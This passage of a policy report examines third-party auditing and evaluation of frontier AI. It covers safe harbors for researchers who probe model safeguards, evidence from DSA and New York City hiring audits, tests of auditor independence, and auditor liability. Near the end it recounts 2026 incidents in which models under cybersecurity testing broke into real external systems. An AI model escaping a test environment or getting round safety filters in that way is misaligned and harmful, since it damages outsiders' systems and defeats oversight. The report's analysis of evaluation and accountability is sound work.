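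The promise in the EU's Code of Practice not to retaliate against evaluators probably would not help Ines, because she used an ordinary account. She would have to rely on Alder's current terms, which might not cover her kind of test.

Developers can also restrict invited access when the risks are greater. In September 2026, Disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter for security researchers, reported that Anthropic had paused external safety testing and that Google had limited a cybersecurity version of Gemini to vetted defenders. Researchers excluded from such programs can test only what the public can use.

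### Statutes and bills

State legislators have mostly not addressed the subject. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examines ten frontier AI measures in seven states, including four already enacted in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The paper is mainly about people who use a model to test other systems. None of the ten measures creates an offense or liability for researchers, and none contains a safe harbor for authorized security research that uses a frontier model.

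Disclose.io does infer an indirect risk, which is that a developer with a legal duty to reduce the danger of cyberattacks has one more reason to refuse any request that looks like hacking. Ines could be hurt in the same way, because her 1,000 questions would look much like an attempt to make a weapon to Alder's monitoring software. Connecticut's law comes closest to recognizing honest research. It defines a cyberattack as access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization", so an authorized test is not one. But the definition does not stop a developer from treating an authorized tester as a criminal, and it does not protect anyone who tests without authorization.

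California's working group recommended a safe harbor for evaluators in 2025, but the legislature left it out of SB 53. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act as introduced would give immunity to licensed verification organizations but not to researchers who test models uninvited.

Britain is closer to a narrow statutory defense. Its planned reform of the Computer Misuse Act would protect only 300 of 69,600 researchers, according to *Policy Pulse*. A defense for so few people would resemble an access program more than a general right to test.

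### Misuse and dangerous findings

Companies worry that a safe harbor would give malicious users an excuse. Suppose Alder's software flags 10,000 accounts a month for trying to get around the filter, and 20 of them belong to researchers. If only 1% of the other users claimed to be researchers, Alder would get about 100 false claims and 20 true ones. It could not investigate them all properly, and might believe people it should ban.

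Advance approval deals with most of this problem. If Ines's university had vouched for her account before she began, Alder could have separated her from the 100 impostors in minutes. But independent researchers, whom access programs already neglect, may have nobody to vouch for them. An appeal after suspension would suit them better, especially if they could show a dated research plan and prompt reports of what they found.

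Publication is harder, because a full account of Ines's method would let other scientists check her 8% but would also let anyone use the method. She could publish the failure rate at once and give the method to Alder and other affected developers, who would have a set time to fix the flaw before she released any details. Without a deadline, Alder could keep asking for more time. If nobody can fix the flaw, or if the answers really could help someone build a weapon, she should probably never publish the details.

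A researcher who publishes nothing still creates some risk. Ines, for example, now has 80 answers that Alder meant to block. Sensible conditions would require her to stop once she had enough evidence of the flaw, store the answers securely and delete them when she finished the work. A safe harbor must also allow for honest mistakes in following such conditions. *Policy Pulse* contrasts a five-agency disclosure guide, which has a model clause protecting a "good-faith effort to comply", with a Latvian draft whose operative text leaves out intent. Under the guide's clause, Ines would keep her protection if she reported a day late because she had misread the rules.

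Someone also has to decide whether the researcher acted in good faith. Alder knows its own systems best, but it would be tempted to find bad faith in someone who had embarrassed it. The university or nonprofit that vouched for her could hear both sides and decide within days, although Alder might reasonably object that the institution also has a reputation to protect.

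## How two earlier audit mandates worked in practice

No law requiring audits of frontier AI developers has produced a report yet, and the Illinois requirement does not begin until 2028. Two older laws on other kinds of software offer some evidence of how audit mandates work. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms and search engines, which published their first reports in late 2024. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to obtain bias audits of software that helps them decide whom to hire. Almost every platform covered by the DSA has published an audit, but in New York researchers found one for fewer than one employer in twenty.

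### How a DSA audit works

The duty applies to services the European Commission has designated as very large, which means they average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* counts 28 such services. The audit covers dozens of duties, from answering complaints promptly to assessing "systemic risks". In the DSA, this term covers problems such as illegal content and harm to children, not the dangers of a particular AI model.

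The company chooses its auditor and pays for the audit. Article 37 of the DSA, reprinted in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, bars a firm from doing these audits for the same company for more than ten years in a row. The firm also cannot sell the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit, and its fee cannot depend on the result.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires the company to give the auditor access to its data, computer systems, testing environments, premises and staff. The auditor must reach "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence. The "limited" assurance that accountants also offer would not be enough. It takes less work and concludes only that nothing suspicious came to light.

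The auditor reaches one of three conclusions on each duty: positive, positive with comments, or negative. "Positive with comments" means the company complied but could improve. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a company that met 79 of 80 duties would get the same opinion as one that met none.

The company has a month to respond in writing to any audit result that is not fully positive. It can reject the auditor's recommendations if it explains why.

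### Mostly negative opinions

*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that three accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, performed 17 of the first 19 audits. Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts negative reports on 18 of the 19 services, all except Wikipedia. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) gives 84%, or 16 services, probably because two reports contained negative conclusions but no overall opinion.

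In the second round, in late 2025, 19 of 23 services received a negative overall opinion. Snapchat's was positive with comments, and only Stripchat, a pornography site, got a fully positive one. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion.

The results for individual duties are more informative. By KPMG's count, 79% of conclusions in the second round were positive and 6% were negative, compared with 72% and 11% in the first. Platforms did worst on the duty to tell people promptly what happened to content they had reported, with 43% of conclusions negative. Some auditors found the three categories too crude. For example, the Google Play audit (Google, 2025) separates partial compliance with a duty from outright noncompliance.

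KPMG describes the trend as steady improvement, but it audits some of these platforms itself. Its overall percentages for individual duties also exclude cases in which auditors reached no conclusion, so the average improves when an auditor changes "negative" to "no conclusion", even if the platform has done nothing.

Companies had published only some of the third-round reports by December 1, 2026, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026).

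### What auditors would not judge

Articles 34 and 35 require platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, the duties most like those of a frontier developer. Auditors gave fewer clear answers on these two articles, as KPMG's figures for the second round show.

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify and assess the risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
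| Consider how features such as recommendations affect them | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
| Keep the supporting documents | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Reduce the risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

Auditors had little trouble checking whether a company had kept its documents. Albert found that on harder questions, first-round auditors mostly checked whether the platform had a documented process. For example, a platform must assess risks before launching a feature that is likely to affect them critically. Three auditors recommended clearer policies on when to do these assessments, but did not say whether any particular launch should have had one.

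The Commission's rules call for more than this. An auditor should consider whether the platform identified its risks appropriately and whether its countermeasures work. But auditors are also supposed to base their criteria on the benchmarks the platform uses to monitor itself, which makes it easy to accept the platform's own view of what is good enough.

Other researchers found similar weaknesses. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) criticizes auditors for failing to set proper criteria, doing little testing and avoiding opinions on recommendation algorithms. Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) studied the audits of 19 services and found significant problems in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency practices. Auditors judged all eight platforms in DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compliant with the duty to let users label paid content, although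 the auditors seemed to disagree about what that duty was.

Auditors also withheld judgment when the Commission was already investigating. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes the three big firms, told its members they should often give no conclusion in such cases, because the Commission might have evidence they had not seen. In the first round, AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok therefore got no conclusion on Articles 34 and 35. Albert suspects that auditors also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them.

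This caution matters more because investigations are slow. The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later for breaking transparency rules, but it had not finished the part of the case about systemic risk. An auditor who waits for the Commission may therefore give no opinion for years on the duties most in doubt.

The Commission could tell auditors to stop doing this. On December 4, 2026, it opened an evaluation of the whole act, but its *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act* does not list audits among the provisions it names for review.

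### Two companies with a critical auditor

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, ignored the industry guidance. It was the only auditor in the first round to give negative conclusions on systemic risks. Among other things, it found that X had not properly examined how its content recommendations and advertising affected those risks. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation, and then replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

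Albert sees X's change of auditor as replacing a critic with a more deferential firm. X may have had other reasons, and some EU audit laws require companies to change auditors periodically. But the new auditor did not follow up on FTI's most important criticisms. KPMG also found it odd that BDO's *2025 X DSA Audit Report* (2025) reaches no negative conclusion on any single duty, yet gives a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram responded to the same problem by giving no overall opinion.

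Pornhub's audits show that a critical auditor can keep its client. Scott and Jahangir report that FTI rated the site noncompliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub again refused to check every visitor's age, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI rejected the argument, but only a regulator or a court can make a company change its policy.

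### New York City's hiring audits

Under Local Law 144, an employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool.

The city's rules define an independent auditor as someone capable of objective and impartial judgment on everything in the audit. This excludes anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. It also excludes anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or the tool's vendor, or has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The employer or vendor can still pay for the audit, and an auditor can take a job with the vendor as soon as the audit ends. The city does not license auditors.

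The central calculation is the "impact ratio." If a tool recommends 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for interview, the women's impact ratio is 30% divided by 40%, or 0.75. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer that posts a ratio of 0.75 can keep using the tool, though it might be sued under other laws.

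*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law still largely lets auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. They can leave out some historical data as long as they disclose this. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) identify further problems with the reliability of the data and the choice of metrics. They work for the audit firm Eticas, so they know the practical difficulties well but also stand to gain from demand for better audits.

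#### 391 employers and 18 audits

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites for the required documents. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%).

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. It covers a tool only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment. The city's rules interpret this narrowly, to mean that the tool's score is the only factor, counts for more than any other factor, or can overrule a human decision. An employer that gives equal weight to a résumé score and an interview could conclude that it needs no audit. It does not have to publish that conclusion, so an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

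Nearly all the audits the researchers found reported impact ratios above 0.8. Most of the tools may have been fair by this measure, but the published audits are probably not a representative sample, because employers with worse results could have stopped using the tool, decided that the law did not cover them, or not posted the audit.

#### The Comptroller's review

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law in its first two years. The department relied on complaints and had received only two, partly because the complaint system did not work well. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, operators misdirected three-quarters of them.

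The department had also checked 32 companies itself and found one case of noncompliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. A sample of 32 companies is too small to estimate a citywide rate, and the 17 cases are uncertain because the auditors, like the students, had difficulty establishing which tools the law covered.

### Coverage, standards and readers

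The two laws differ most clearly in who decides whether a company is covered. In the EU, platforms count their own users, but the Commission designates them and publishes the list, so anyone can see whose report is missing. KPMG could name two designated services, Temu and XNXX, that had published no audit by December 2025. In New York, each employer decides privately whether the law covers it, so nobody could compile a list of missing audits.

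Illinois falls somewhere in between. Developers judge for themselves whether they are covered, but the state will publish the names of those that file. Because there are so few frontier developers, someone would probably notice if a covered company were missing from the list.

The choice of standard involves a harder tradeoff between comparable results and broad coverage. New York's formula produces comparable numbers, but it covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool that rejects every applicant over 50 could get a perfect result. The DSA's broad risk duties could cover almost any serious problem, but auditors mostly just checked paperwork. Illinois's audit against the developer's own framework resembles the DSA approach, and auditors may likewise fall back on checking paperwork when they have to assess internal controls.

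DSA audits go to the Commission and national regulators as well as the public. Scott (2025), in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, describes officials searching the first round of reports for the most common risks. The documents are so long and legalistic that Scott and Jahangir's publication built a searchable library of them. New York City's Local Law 144 does not require employers to send their audits to the city. It relies on job applicants to notice a missing audit and complain, even though they may not know that software rejected them. In Illinois, two state offices will receive the reports, which will avoid New York's mistake if staff there read them.

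### Where the comparison fails

Platforms make millions of similar decisions, so an auditor can check a sample. If a platform mishandles 2% of complaints, a random sample of 200 has about a 98% chance of including at least one mistake. But 200 random conversations with a model have only about a 0.02% chance of including one where it gives usable help with a biological weapon, if that happens once in a million conversations. To find such a failure, the auditor would need experts who know how to provoke it. The platform audits are therefore a better guide to Illinois's compliance audit than to the external evaluations in the EU's Code of Practice.

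Frontier developers are also fewer and better known than New York's employers, so they are unlikely to evade the law en masse, as those employers may have done. But their audit reports will go out of date faster. A developer may have replaced the audited model twice by the time anyone reads the report, whereas a social network is still much the same service when its annual report is read.

OpenAI, a frontier developer, will soon face a DSA audit because the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on August 31, 2026. According to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), OpenAI had reported 159.1 million EU users of its search function, which will need independent audits. OpenAI must comply by January 2027, and under the Commission's timetable the first audit should be finished about a year later, as the Illinois audit duty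 begins. The auditor will check whether OpenAI meets its duties as a search engine, and could find that it meets them all without testing whether the underlying model can help someone build a weapon.

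## Independence, qualifications, access and liability compared

This table covers the measures that set terms for outside assessors. It omits SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act because they only require developers to describe how they use third parties. The published summary of California's ASSURE Act specifies few of these terms.

| Measure | Status | What the outsider assesses | Independence test | Qualification test | Access | Who gets the full report | Consequences for the assessor |
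|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Vetoed; audit would have been compulsory | Compliance with the bill's safety duties | Undefined | Best practices and state rules | Unredacted documents as necessary | Developer; Attorney General on request | Fines for knowing misstatements |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | A model's systemic risks | No financial, operational or management dependence | Expertise in the risk and in evaluation | Model and information, where appropriate | Developer and AI Office, subject to confidentiality | None set |
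| Illinois act | Binding from 2028 | Compliance with section 10 of the act | No financial interest in either direction | Demonstrated competence | Reasonably necessary materials | Developer | None set |
| SB 813 | Voluntary for developers | Risks of an AI system or model | No operational or management dependence | State designation | No right of access | Unspecified | Loss of designation |
| AB 1405 | Audits optional; registration binding from 2029 | Controls needed to comply with state law | No relationship likely to impair independence | A competent team, which the state need not check | No right of access | Audited company | Removal from the registry |
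| S10373 (New York bill) | Would be binding | Compliance with the framework, plus redactions and public statements | No financial stake | Accreditation from 2029 | Documents, and more if the state office requires it | Developer; state on request | Loss of accreditation |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit (bill) | Would be binding | Compliance with the framework | No financial interest in either direction | Demonstrated competence | Materials, staff and systems | Developer; perhaps the Commerce Department | None set |
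| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment (bill) | Would be binding | Whether safeguards keep risk acceptable | Part of licensing | Federal license | Materials, staff and systems | Developer and Commerce Department | Loss of license; immunity from most claims over catastrophes |

Illinois has the only compulsory audit that is already law, but its independence test depends on an undefined term. The strictest test is in the EU Code, which companies can decline to sign.

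### One evaluator under four independence tests

Suppose a nonprofit evaluator, Cedar, gets 60% of its income from a developer, Alder. Alder also gives Cedar free access to its models, and one of Cedar's board members owns Alder shares.

Cedar's income from Alder would almost certainly disqualify it under the EU Code. The Code sets no percentage threshold, but Cedar would probably close without Alder's money, so it depends on Alder financially.

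In Illinois, what the money pays for matters more than the amount. The General Assembly banned a "financial interest" without defining it, but expressly allowed payment for the audit. If the whole 60% is audit fees, Cedar probably qualifies. If some of it comes from grants or consulting, a court would have to decide whether that is a financial interest.

The version of SB 813 that GovBuddy published allows payment at market rates and prohibits operational and management dependence, but not financial dependence. Cedar could qualify by showing that the money does not affect its judgment. The state agency has not yet written its final criteria and could add a limit on income from one client.

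AB 1405 bars an audit if the auditor has a relationship that "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence, according to the digest on CalMatters. Nobody would have to prove that Cedar was actually biased. The threat of losing 60% of its income looks like a good reason to expect bias, though AB 1405 allows reasonable audit fees and doesn't specify a percentage either. The test covers only covered audits, so it probably wouldn't apply if Cedar only measured what Alder's models can do.

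Free access to the models would not disqualify Cedar under any of the four. An evaluator cannot test a model without access, and the EU Code requires signatories to give some evaluators free access after release. But Alder might also give Cedar $500,000 of computing for unrelated research. Illinois and SB 813 forbid payment that depends on the results, but neither specifies whether such a benefit counts as payment. AB 1405's broader wording could cover it.

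The board member's shares are the hardest part. The Illinois ban applies to the auditing organization and does not mention its directors. The audit report must disclose conflicts of "any personnel involved in the audit", so it might not cover a board member who stayed out of the audit. Under SB 813, Cedar would be expected to manage the conflict, perhaps by excluding that person from decisions about Alder. Under AB 1405, a $2,000 holding would probably be harmless, but a $20 million one would not. The EU Code requires conflict-of-interest policies but does not specify whether one director's shares make an organization dependent.

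Cedar would therefore fail in the EU, might fail under AB 1405, and could pass in Illinois and under SB 813.

The EU may soon assess independence more precisely. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a system that the AI Office is developing to score evaluators on their qualifications and their financial and management independence. Experts from 19 organizations discussed the proposal in July 2026, and the office may still change it. A score suits independence better than a pass or fail, because an evaluator that gets 5% of its income from Alder depends on it far less than one that gets 60%.

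Evaluators have also proposed standards for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls on developers not to own or govern evaluation organizations, have "other significant commercial business" with them, or make payment depend on findings. Cedar could meet those conditions if its 60% came entirely from evaluations.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticizes the Forum's longer standard for not covering recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Cedar would appear independent if it replaced Alder's money with a grant from a foundation whose founder owned Alder shares. The Illinois act does not mention donors.

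### Does payment by the audited company compromise the audit?

An auditor that needs repeat business has a reason to avoid upsetting its client. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that this pressure is especially strong in AI, where many assessors are small and can easily come to depend on the companies they assess. Such firms may fear being replaced, as X replaced a platform auditor that had criticized it, although Pornhub kept a critical auditor for a second year.

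Auditors' concern for their reputations, which defenders of the usual arrangement can cite as a safeguard, does not always prevent lenient audits. The Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's books, but fear for its reputation did not stop Andersen from approving them. Reputation may restrain AI safety auditors even less, because accounting fraud usually ends in missing money, while a lenient safety audit might never come to light if no disaster followed.

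The best direct evidence comes from a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Industrial plants there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when true emissions were typically higher. For some plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became more truthful, and the plants polluted less.

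The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the pool alone. The researchers could also remeasure a chimney's emissions, but it is much harder to recheck a judgment about whether Alder's safety staff have enough authority. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that letting a company choose and pay its own auditor can corrupt the audit.

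The Federation of American Scientists proposes a similar arrangement for AI. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers and assign an auditor to each audit. Fathom describes an industry framework that also favors pooled funding, with safeguards against developers shopping for lenient evaluators.

If ten developers paid equally into a pool that supplied 60% of Cedar's income, each would account for 6%, so Alder could no longer threaten Cedar by withdrawing its business. But the Federation's fee would be optional, so a developer that disliked its assigned auditor might leave. A compulsory fee would prevent that, though the developers could still lobby together for a smaller pool.

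Pooled money would not remove every source of pressure, because some do not depend on who pays for the evaluation. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who receives a job offer from the company during the evaluation and worries that he would lose both the job and any future access if his report were critical. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people moving between developers and auditors in either direction, and standard contract terms to make it harder to shop for a favorable auditor.

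Control over publication is another source of pressure. The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to have full editorial control, while OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The two are compatible if the delay is limited, as it is for some evaluators under the EU Code.

State assignment would prevent developers from choosing their own auditors, but it would give a great deal of power to whoever makes the assignments. An official could send a weak team to a politically favored company. The Federation argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, which is partly why it wants private auditors. Assigning qualified auditors at random, as in Gujarat, would leave officials less discretion.

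### Are there enough qualified auditors?

Opponents of audit mandates often argue that hardly anyone can do the work. *Going pro* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2025) described the business of checking AI systems as fragmented and largely ad hoc. The field has since attracted more attention, and perhaps more people. *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September calling for standards. Signing a letter does not show that someone can run an audit. The AI Office's workshop is better evidence of capacity, because the office selected 20 organizations partly for their experience in evaluating general-purpose models and their systemic risks.

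External evaluation may need fairly few people. If ten developers each needed five auditors for 60 working days a year, the total would be 3,000 working days, or about 14 full-time jobs. Testing under the EU Code would take more. If those developers each released three flagship models a year, and a team of three spent 20 days per model on each of the Code's four main risks, the total would be 7,200 working days, or about 33 full-time jobs, not counting the time needed to design the tests and write the reports.

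The shortage is probably of particular skills. A virologist cannot replace a hacking expert, and two developers may want the same team in the same month. Strict independence rules also reduce the supply of evaluators. If eight of the AI Office's 20 organizations had recently done other work for Alder, only 12 could assess it, and perhaps two of those would know enough about biological weapons.

How many auditors count as qualified also depends on how much certainty the public wants. AVERI, the organization that led the paper by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can trust an audit's conclusions:

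- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. The paper recommends this level as a baseline for all frontier AI.
- **AAL-2** requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at risks across the company. This is the paper's near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
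- **AAL-3** takes still less on trust, but is not yet technically or organizationally feasible.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. This is not feasible yet either.

Auditors therefore could not provide the highest levels today, however many of them there were. An Illinois auditor will examine a whole company's compliance, which resembles AAL-2, but may have to trust the documents the company provides, which is closer to AAL-1. Requiring auditors to state a level in their reports would help readers judge how thorough each audit was.

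To increase the supply of auditors, Brundage and colleagues recommend accreditation with separate endorsements for different specialties, and teams drawn from several organizations. They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Many of the paper's contributors work for organizations that could sell or perform audits, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in a larger market. The European think tank interface recommends public grants, competitions and more testing capacity within governments. Government testers would not depend on Alder for business, though Alder could still hire them away.

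### Can an audit of documents show that a model is safe?

An audit of documents can show that a company lacks evidence for a safety claim, but it cannot establish that the model is safe. If the company claims to have tested its model for biological risk but has no record of a test, the auditor has found a serious problem without access to the model. The test may still have been too easy even if the records are perfect.

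Testing the model directly has limits too. Brundage and colleagues warn against treating one component as representative of the whole company, because harm can also come from weak security, bad decisions or a model the company uses only internally. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* makes a similar point about past outside evaluations, which mostly tested models through external interfaces before release. A model might refuse every dangerous request from Cedar while Alder's researchers use an unfiltered copy with broad access to the company's computers.

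Testing the model alone can also underestimate what it can do with the right tools. According to Fathom's summary, OpenAI guidance emphasizes that a model's performance depends on its tools, memory and computing budget. If Cedar tests Alder's model in March and Alder gives it a web browser in April, the March result may no longer mean much. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold and to lapse when those conditions change.

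The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* describes eight factors that outside assessment needs to be effective. It also warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most consequential ways harm arises, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public.

All three could happen with the Illinois audit. The auditor has no duty to question Alder's unreachable danger threshold. The audit concentrates on catastrophic risk, so it would probably miss the decimal-point error that injured Lena, the pharmacy customer. Alder could also advertise a clean compliance report to people who mistake it for proof of safety. The audit can still be useful, but these weaknesses are good reasons to describe its scope prominently in every report.

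Evaluators could answer more questions by combining documents, interviews and testing. GovAI recommends that developers give embedded evaluators access to their internal systems, staff and documents, and that the evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly. It would start with how developers monitor the AI agents they use internally, what those agents are permitted to do, and whether the models are aligned. Even this access would support conclusions only about the risks the evaluators examined.

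### What a hired auditor risks

The Illinois act sets no penalty for auditors and gives private individuals no right to sue over violations. But an auditor that signed a careless or false report could be sued under other laws for breach of contract, negligence or fraud.

Alder would have the clearest claim against a careless auditor, because the two have a contract, but it would have little reason to complain about a report that was too favorable. The contract might also cap the auditor's liability, which the act does not forbid.

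Outsiders would have a harder time suing an auditor for negligence. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), California's Supreme Court held that an accounting firm generally owed a duty of care only to its client, so most investors who relied on a careless audit could not sue for ordinary negligence. People whom the auditor specifically intended to influence had a better chance, and the court left fraud claims open. A court might apply the same rules to an AI auditor when an investor loses money.

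Courts could treat physical injury differently. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeals court allowed a shopper who slipped in new shoes to sue the magazine publisher whose seal of approval the shoes carried. If the pharmacy's chatbot displayed a badge reading "Verified safe by Cedar" and Lena relied on it, she could make a similar argument. Her case would be much weaker if Cedar had only confirmed, in a report she never read, that Alder followed its framework.

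None of the enacted laws in the table shields a hired auditor from such lawsuits. The FRONTIER Act would shield even careless IVOs from most claims over catastrophes. The conditional safe harbor that Brundage and colleagues favor seems better, because it would protect auditors who missed something only if they had worked carefully.

AB 1405 could make claims against careless auditors easier to prove, because it requires auditors to keep their reports and supporting documents for ten years. Illinois auditors may have much less to show a court, because developers can restrict the auditors' notes.

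### When a test harms an outsider

An evaluation can itself cause harm. Singer and colleagues note that models gained unauthorized access to external databases in 2026. The best-known case was the OpenAI attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. CNN and The Indian Express reported similar intrusions by models from Meta and Google.

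Outside testers appear to have been involved in some of the 2026 incidents. After incidents in external test environments, OpenAI announced its review of requests for internet access, and UK government testers reported a case separate from Anthropic's four. But this does not establish that an outsider's mistake let any particular model out.

Suppose Cedar tests Alder's new model for hacking ability and the model breaks into a hospital's server. The hospital could sue both for negligence. The more obvious defendant would be Cedar if it had left the test computer connected to the internet, or Alder if it had supplied the computer and assured Cedar that it was sealed off. A court would ask whether the danger was foreseeable, and after the summer of 2026 neither could easily deny that it was.

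Criminal liability is less likely if the escape was an accident. The main offenses in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act require intentional or knowing access, and neither Cedar nor Alder meant to enter the hospital's system. Someone who noticed the intrusion and let the test continue would be at greater risk of criminal liability.

The audit laws do little to settle who would pay. Illinois requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but a break-in that injured nobody might not qualify. The act also does not divide responsibility between a developer and its tester. SB 813 makes an audit that followed a recognized standard relevant to a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, which might help Alder show that it had been careful. The FRONTIER Act's immunity concerns catastrophes, so it probably would not protect an IVO whose test caused an ordinary break-in.

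Cedar and Alder could settle much of this in a contract specifying who controls the network, who watches the test and can stop it, and who pays if a model escapes. Alder would be better able to pay, but making it liable for every accident would give Cedar less reason to check its own equipment. Insurance for both would help the hospital collect, since a small nonprofit could go bankrupt long before covering the damage.
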